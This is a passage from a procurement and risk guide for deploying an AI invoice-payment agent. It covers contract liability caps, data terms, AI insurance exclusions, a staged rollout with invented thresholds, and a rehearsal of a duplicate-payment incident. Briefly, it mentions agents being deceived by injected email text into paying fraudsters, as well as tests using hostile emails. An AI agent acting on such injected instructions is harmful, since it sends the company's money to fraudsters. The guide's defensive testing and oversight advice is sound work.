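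A provider's liability cap matters as much as the promises in its contract. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* reports that Anthropic's commercial terms limit total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. It lists the provision for 285 of 352 platforms. A ConductAtlas summary from May 2026 describes a similar cap in OpenAI's business terms.

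Under such a cap, Tilbrook would owe at most €15,600 after a full year, which is less than the €20,000 exposure. If the loss came after two months, the cap would be only €2,600, because the company would have paid only two monthly fees. Buyers therefore have the least protection early on, when they are least familiar with the agent. A cap set at a fixed sum avoids this. The contract should also classify money sent to the wrong account as a direct loss, or the provider may argue that the exclusion of indirect losses applies. The exceptions to the cap are also worth reading. For example, an earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* exempted gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the cap.

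Beta features usually come with much weaker terms:

- OpenAI offers them "as-is" and excludes them from its indemnities.
- Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for them to $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is less.
- Google Cloud limits its liability to $25,000 or the contract's normal cap, whichever is less, and may change or withdraw a preview without notice. Its data processing terms normally do not apply to previews, and it advises customers not to use them for personal data.

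The company should ask Tilbrook to keep beta features out of the live agent, including beta models from its own suppliers.

### Gaps in standard terms on notice, data and testing

In its data processing addendum, which took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to report a personal data breach "without undue delay". The addendum sets no deadline in hours, and the promise covers only security breaches that affect personal data. A provider bound by such a clause would not have to report a fault that made an agent pay the same invoice twice.

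The addendum gives customers 30 days to object to a new subcontractor that handles personal data. If the two sides can't resolve the objection, either can end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds the unused prepaid fees. But OpenAI can announce the change in a blog post, and customers receive an email only if they subscribe, which a small buyer can do in a minute.

A provider's promise about data may also depend on its model developer. Anthropic can designate some models as "Covered Models". It may keep customers' inputs and outputs for these models and review them for safety, even if it has otherwise agreed to keep nothing. If Tilbrook used one of these models, its promise of zero retention would be wrong. The company should ask which retention rule applies to each model the agent can use.

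Notice clauses can also fail to cover a change of model. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's business customers may terminate, with 30 days' notice, if OpenAI notifies them of a material reduction in the service. A more capable model is unlikely to count as a reduction, even though it could handle the company's invoices differently.

Google Cloud allows customers to benchmark its services but not to let a third party do so. Its terms do not make clear whether hiring a security tester would break this rule, so a buyer should get written permission first. OpenAI's addendum allows one audit a year at the customer's expense, to the extent that data protection law requires it. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead.

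### When the terms are not negotiable

A company that pays €1,300 a month has little influence over a large provider's lawyers. It can still choose between published plans, and a business plan often has better data terms than a consumer one. It can also pay monthly, so that leaving costs little. Before signing, it can send the provider a few precise questions and ask for the answers to be written into the order form. "How many hours after discovering a stolen token will you tell us?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Do you have an incident process?"

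Beyond that, the company has to rely on the substitutes in the contract table, which protect its money better than its data. If the data terms are unacceptable and the provider won't change them, the company should send the provider less data or not sign the contract.

### Insurers' exclusions and cover

Insurers are starting to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI from the Insurance Services Office. They remove general liability cover for harms such as bodily injury, property damage and defamation-type claims. Fenwick, a law firm, dates the new exclusion to January 2026.

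For the invoice agent, these exclusions probably change little. General liability policies mainly cover claims by other people for injury or damage, so a payment to a fraudster was unlikely to qualify anyway. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley could matter more because it removes cover for almost any use of AI from policies for directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary duties. If shareholders sued the directors over a large loss caused by the agent, a policy with this exclusion might not cover the claim.

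A Verisk executive who helped write the three ISO exclusion forms told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, expects most kinds of policy to get some version of an AI exclusion, though she thinks some insurers will cover the risk for a higher premium. She also notes that courts have not yet interpreted the wording in a leading case.

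Jones Day (2026), another law firm, suggests that existing cyber or property insurance may still cover some business interruption caused by AI. Fenwick says cyber policies could also cover data breaches involving AI systems, but that insurers now exclude AI more often than they expressly include it.

The company should ask its insurer whether the policy would pay if the agent, using valid credentials, sent money to a fraudster because of text in an email. Payment fraud often falls under crime insurance, and some crime policies pay only if an employee was deceived. An insurer could argue that only software was deceived. The company should get the answer in writing and ask again at each renewal.

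### Agents that arrive in an existing product

Many companies will get their first agent without buying one. Suppose a company approved its accounting software four years ago, and the supplier now adds a "payments assistant" in a routine update. The assistant can use the permissions the software already has. Since there is no new purchase, nobody asks the security team to review it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *When Agentic AI Becomes Your Riskiest Third Party* proposes classifying such products by whether they can only read, suggest actions for approval, or act alone. The accounting software has moved from the first or second group to the third, so the old approval no longer describes it. Under Google Cloud's terms, a finished service can contain a preview feature or model, and the weaker preview terms may apply to that part.

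The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a rule that would catch this. The university's security team reviews a vendor's system whenever the product changes, particularly for new model versions, and reviews the use case again when that changes significantly. A company of 600 people could not review every update so thoroughly, but it could limit full reviews to updates that let the software take a new action, read a new data source or start work without a person.

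The contract should require the provider to keep new agent features off until the company turns them on. The company can check that the provider has done so after each major update by looking for new functions on the administrator's page and new application names in its logs. If the provider can't disable the agent, the company can remove the software's payment permission and see whether the functions it needs still work.

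### Extra duties for financial firms

Banks, insurers and other regulated firms have less freedom to accept a provider's standard terms. Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts* explains that they remain accountable for work they outsource. The law firm advises them to ask whether a supplier uses agents for tasks that people used to do, and where people are still involved. If people only supervise the agent or take no part, the regulated firm will probably want "circuit breakers" that disable the agent when its confidence score falls too low or when it attempts an action outside strict limits.

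The second trigger is more dependable, because a model can give wrong answers with high confidence. Pinsent Masons also recommends checking for protection against prompt injection, records of access to the model, and an AI-specific incident procedure.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Each contract must cover where the provider processes data, how the firm gets its data back, help during incidents, and termination rights. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for extensive audit and inspection rights, cooperation with security testing, and an exit plan with a transition period.

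An addendum that allows one audit a year, or a summary in its place, would not suit such a function. The invented company is not a financial firm, but if Tilbrook already sells to banks, it has probably agreed to stronger terms for them, and the company can ask for the same terms.

### Four stages, with numbers set in advance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it. They do not suggest thresholds, so the ones below are invented.

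| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for advancing | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only, four weeks | Read invoices and orders, and write a report that nobody uses for payments | At most 6 errors in 1,200 invoices | Any attempt to act outside the task: return to the test copy |
| 2. Proposals, eight weeks | Prepare 20 payments a day for a clerk to approve | At most 3 wrong proposals in 800, and clerks refuse at least 18 of 20 planted false requests | 3 wrong proposals in a week: return to stage 1 |
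| 3. Limited payments, twelve weeks | Pay up to €200 at a time and €2,000 a day, to accounts on file | At most 3 wrong amounts in 900 payments, with no duplicates and no payment without an order | One duplicate or one payment without an order: return to stage 2 that day |
| 4. Wider limits | Pay up to €500 at a time and €10,000 a day, to accounts on file | None; clerks keep the larger payments | Two errors in a monthly sample of 60, or one payment without an order: return to stage 2 |

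Six errors in 1,200 invoices is a rate of 0.5%, and the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The conditions for leaving stages 2 and 3 give similar bounds. In stage 2, the agent prepares only 20 payments a day so that a clerk has time to check each one properly. Staff process the other invoices as before. If the company needs two days to notice a problem, its maximum exposure is €4,000 in stage 3 and €20,000 in stage 4.

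The size of the monthly sample in stage 4 is a compromise between reliability and the clerks' time. If the true error rate stays at 0.5%, two or more errors will turn up by chance in about 4% of months, and the company will step back unnecessarily. If the rate rises to 5%, the company will detect the increase in about 81% of months.

Months of processing honest invoices provide little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack. The company should therefore repeat its hostile tests in the test copy before moving the agent to each new stage, using the permissions it would have there. The six agencies also want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. The company could require the finance director's approval to move the agent to the next stage but let any clerk move it back, so that nobody has to find a manager before stopping a bad payment.

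### Events that call for a new assessment

Some events should send the agent back to stage 2 until the company has repeated the relevant tests:

- The provider changes the model, the standing instructions or a tool.
- The company gives the agent a new permission, data source or task.
- An attack or error gets past a control that the company relied on.

Other events are reasons to review the evidence again, which may take only an hour. These include an incident at the provider or one of its subcontractors, a new owner, an expired certificate, a change in the insurance policy, or a sharp rise in the number of invoices.

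If Tilbrook updates its instructions every week, the company can't spend four days on tests each time. It could run a short set of 30 invoices, 20 hostile emails and the four checks of fixed limits after each update, and the full programme only when the model or the permissions change.

### Rehearsing one incident

The agencies recommend testing incident procedures, but none of their 108 recommendations explains how to recover a wrong payment. The company can rehearse this in an afternoon with test accounts. For example, the exercise could suppose that a clerk discovers at 10 a.m. that the agent has paid 14 invoices twice, overpaying by €3,920. Nine of the duplicate payments, worth €2,520, are still waiting at the bank, and the other five have already gone out.

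1. **Stop the agent, 10.00.** The clerk presses the stop button and checks the payment log for later requests. She does not delete the agent's notes or restore an earlier version, since either could destroy evidence.
2. **Revoke the tokens, 10.05.** An administrator revokes access in the payment, order and mail systems, including any refresh tokens. The administrator then tries an old token to confirm that it fails.
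3. **Preserve the logs, 10.10.** The administrator exports the provider's log and the company's own, copies the agent's notes, and suspends automatic deletion. The company also asks the provider and the makers of the tools to keep their records.
4. **Reverse the payments, also from 10.10.** A second clerk cancels the nine waiting payments, asks the bank to recall the other five and phones the suppliers on known numbers.

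Two people have to work at the same time because a payment can leave the bank while someone is still exporting logs. The duplicates went to real suppliers, who will probably return the money or deduct it from the next invoice. If the five payments had gone to a fraudster's account, the money might have been lost for good, because a bank can request a recall but often cannot force the recipient's bank to return the money.

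The preserved logs may serve as evidence for or against the company. White's *Considerations for tackling agentic AI risks* reports a Snap lawyer's warning that records of how autonomous systems make decisions could become discoverable in litigation. The company should agree with its lawyer on what to keep and for how long before any incident, because deleting records afterwards would look much worse.

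The exercise should record measurements such as the minutes until the last accepted request and the time the provider took to answer its emergency line. The company should repeat it once outside office hours, since the agent also runs at night. Clerks should then process a full day's 60 invoices without the agent. If they no longer can, the company will be under pressure during a real incident to restart the agent before anyone knows what caused the problem.

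### Leaving the provider

The company needs the same ability when the contract ends. It should first export the logs, the agent's instructions and notes, and the records of approvals, because it may need them in a later dispute. It should then revoke every token, disable the agent's identity and close the separate bank account. It should ask for deletion only after completing these steps.

Under its addendum, OpenAI returns or deletes personal data "at Customer's instruction", so a customer should state in writing which it wants. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's business terms provide for deletion within 30 days of termination, with two exceptions. The company should ask Tilbrook which copies remain in backups, which subcontractors have confirmed deletion, and when the last copy will be deleted. It can't verify the answers from outside, but it can try the old tokens again a month later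 to check that every system rejects them.
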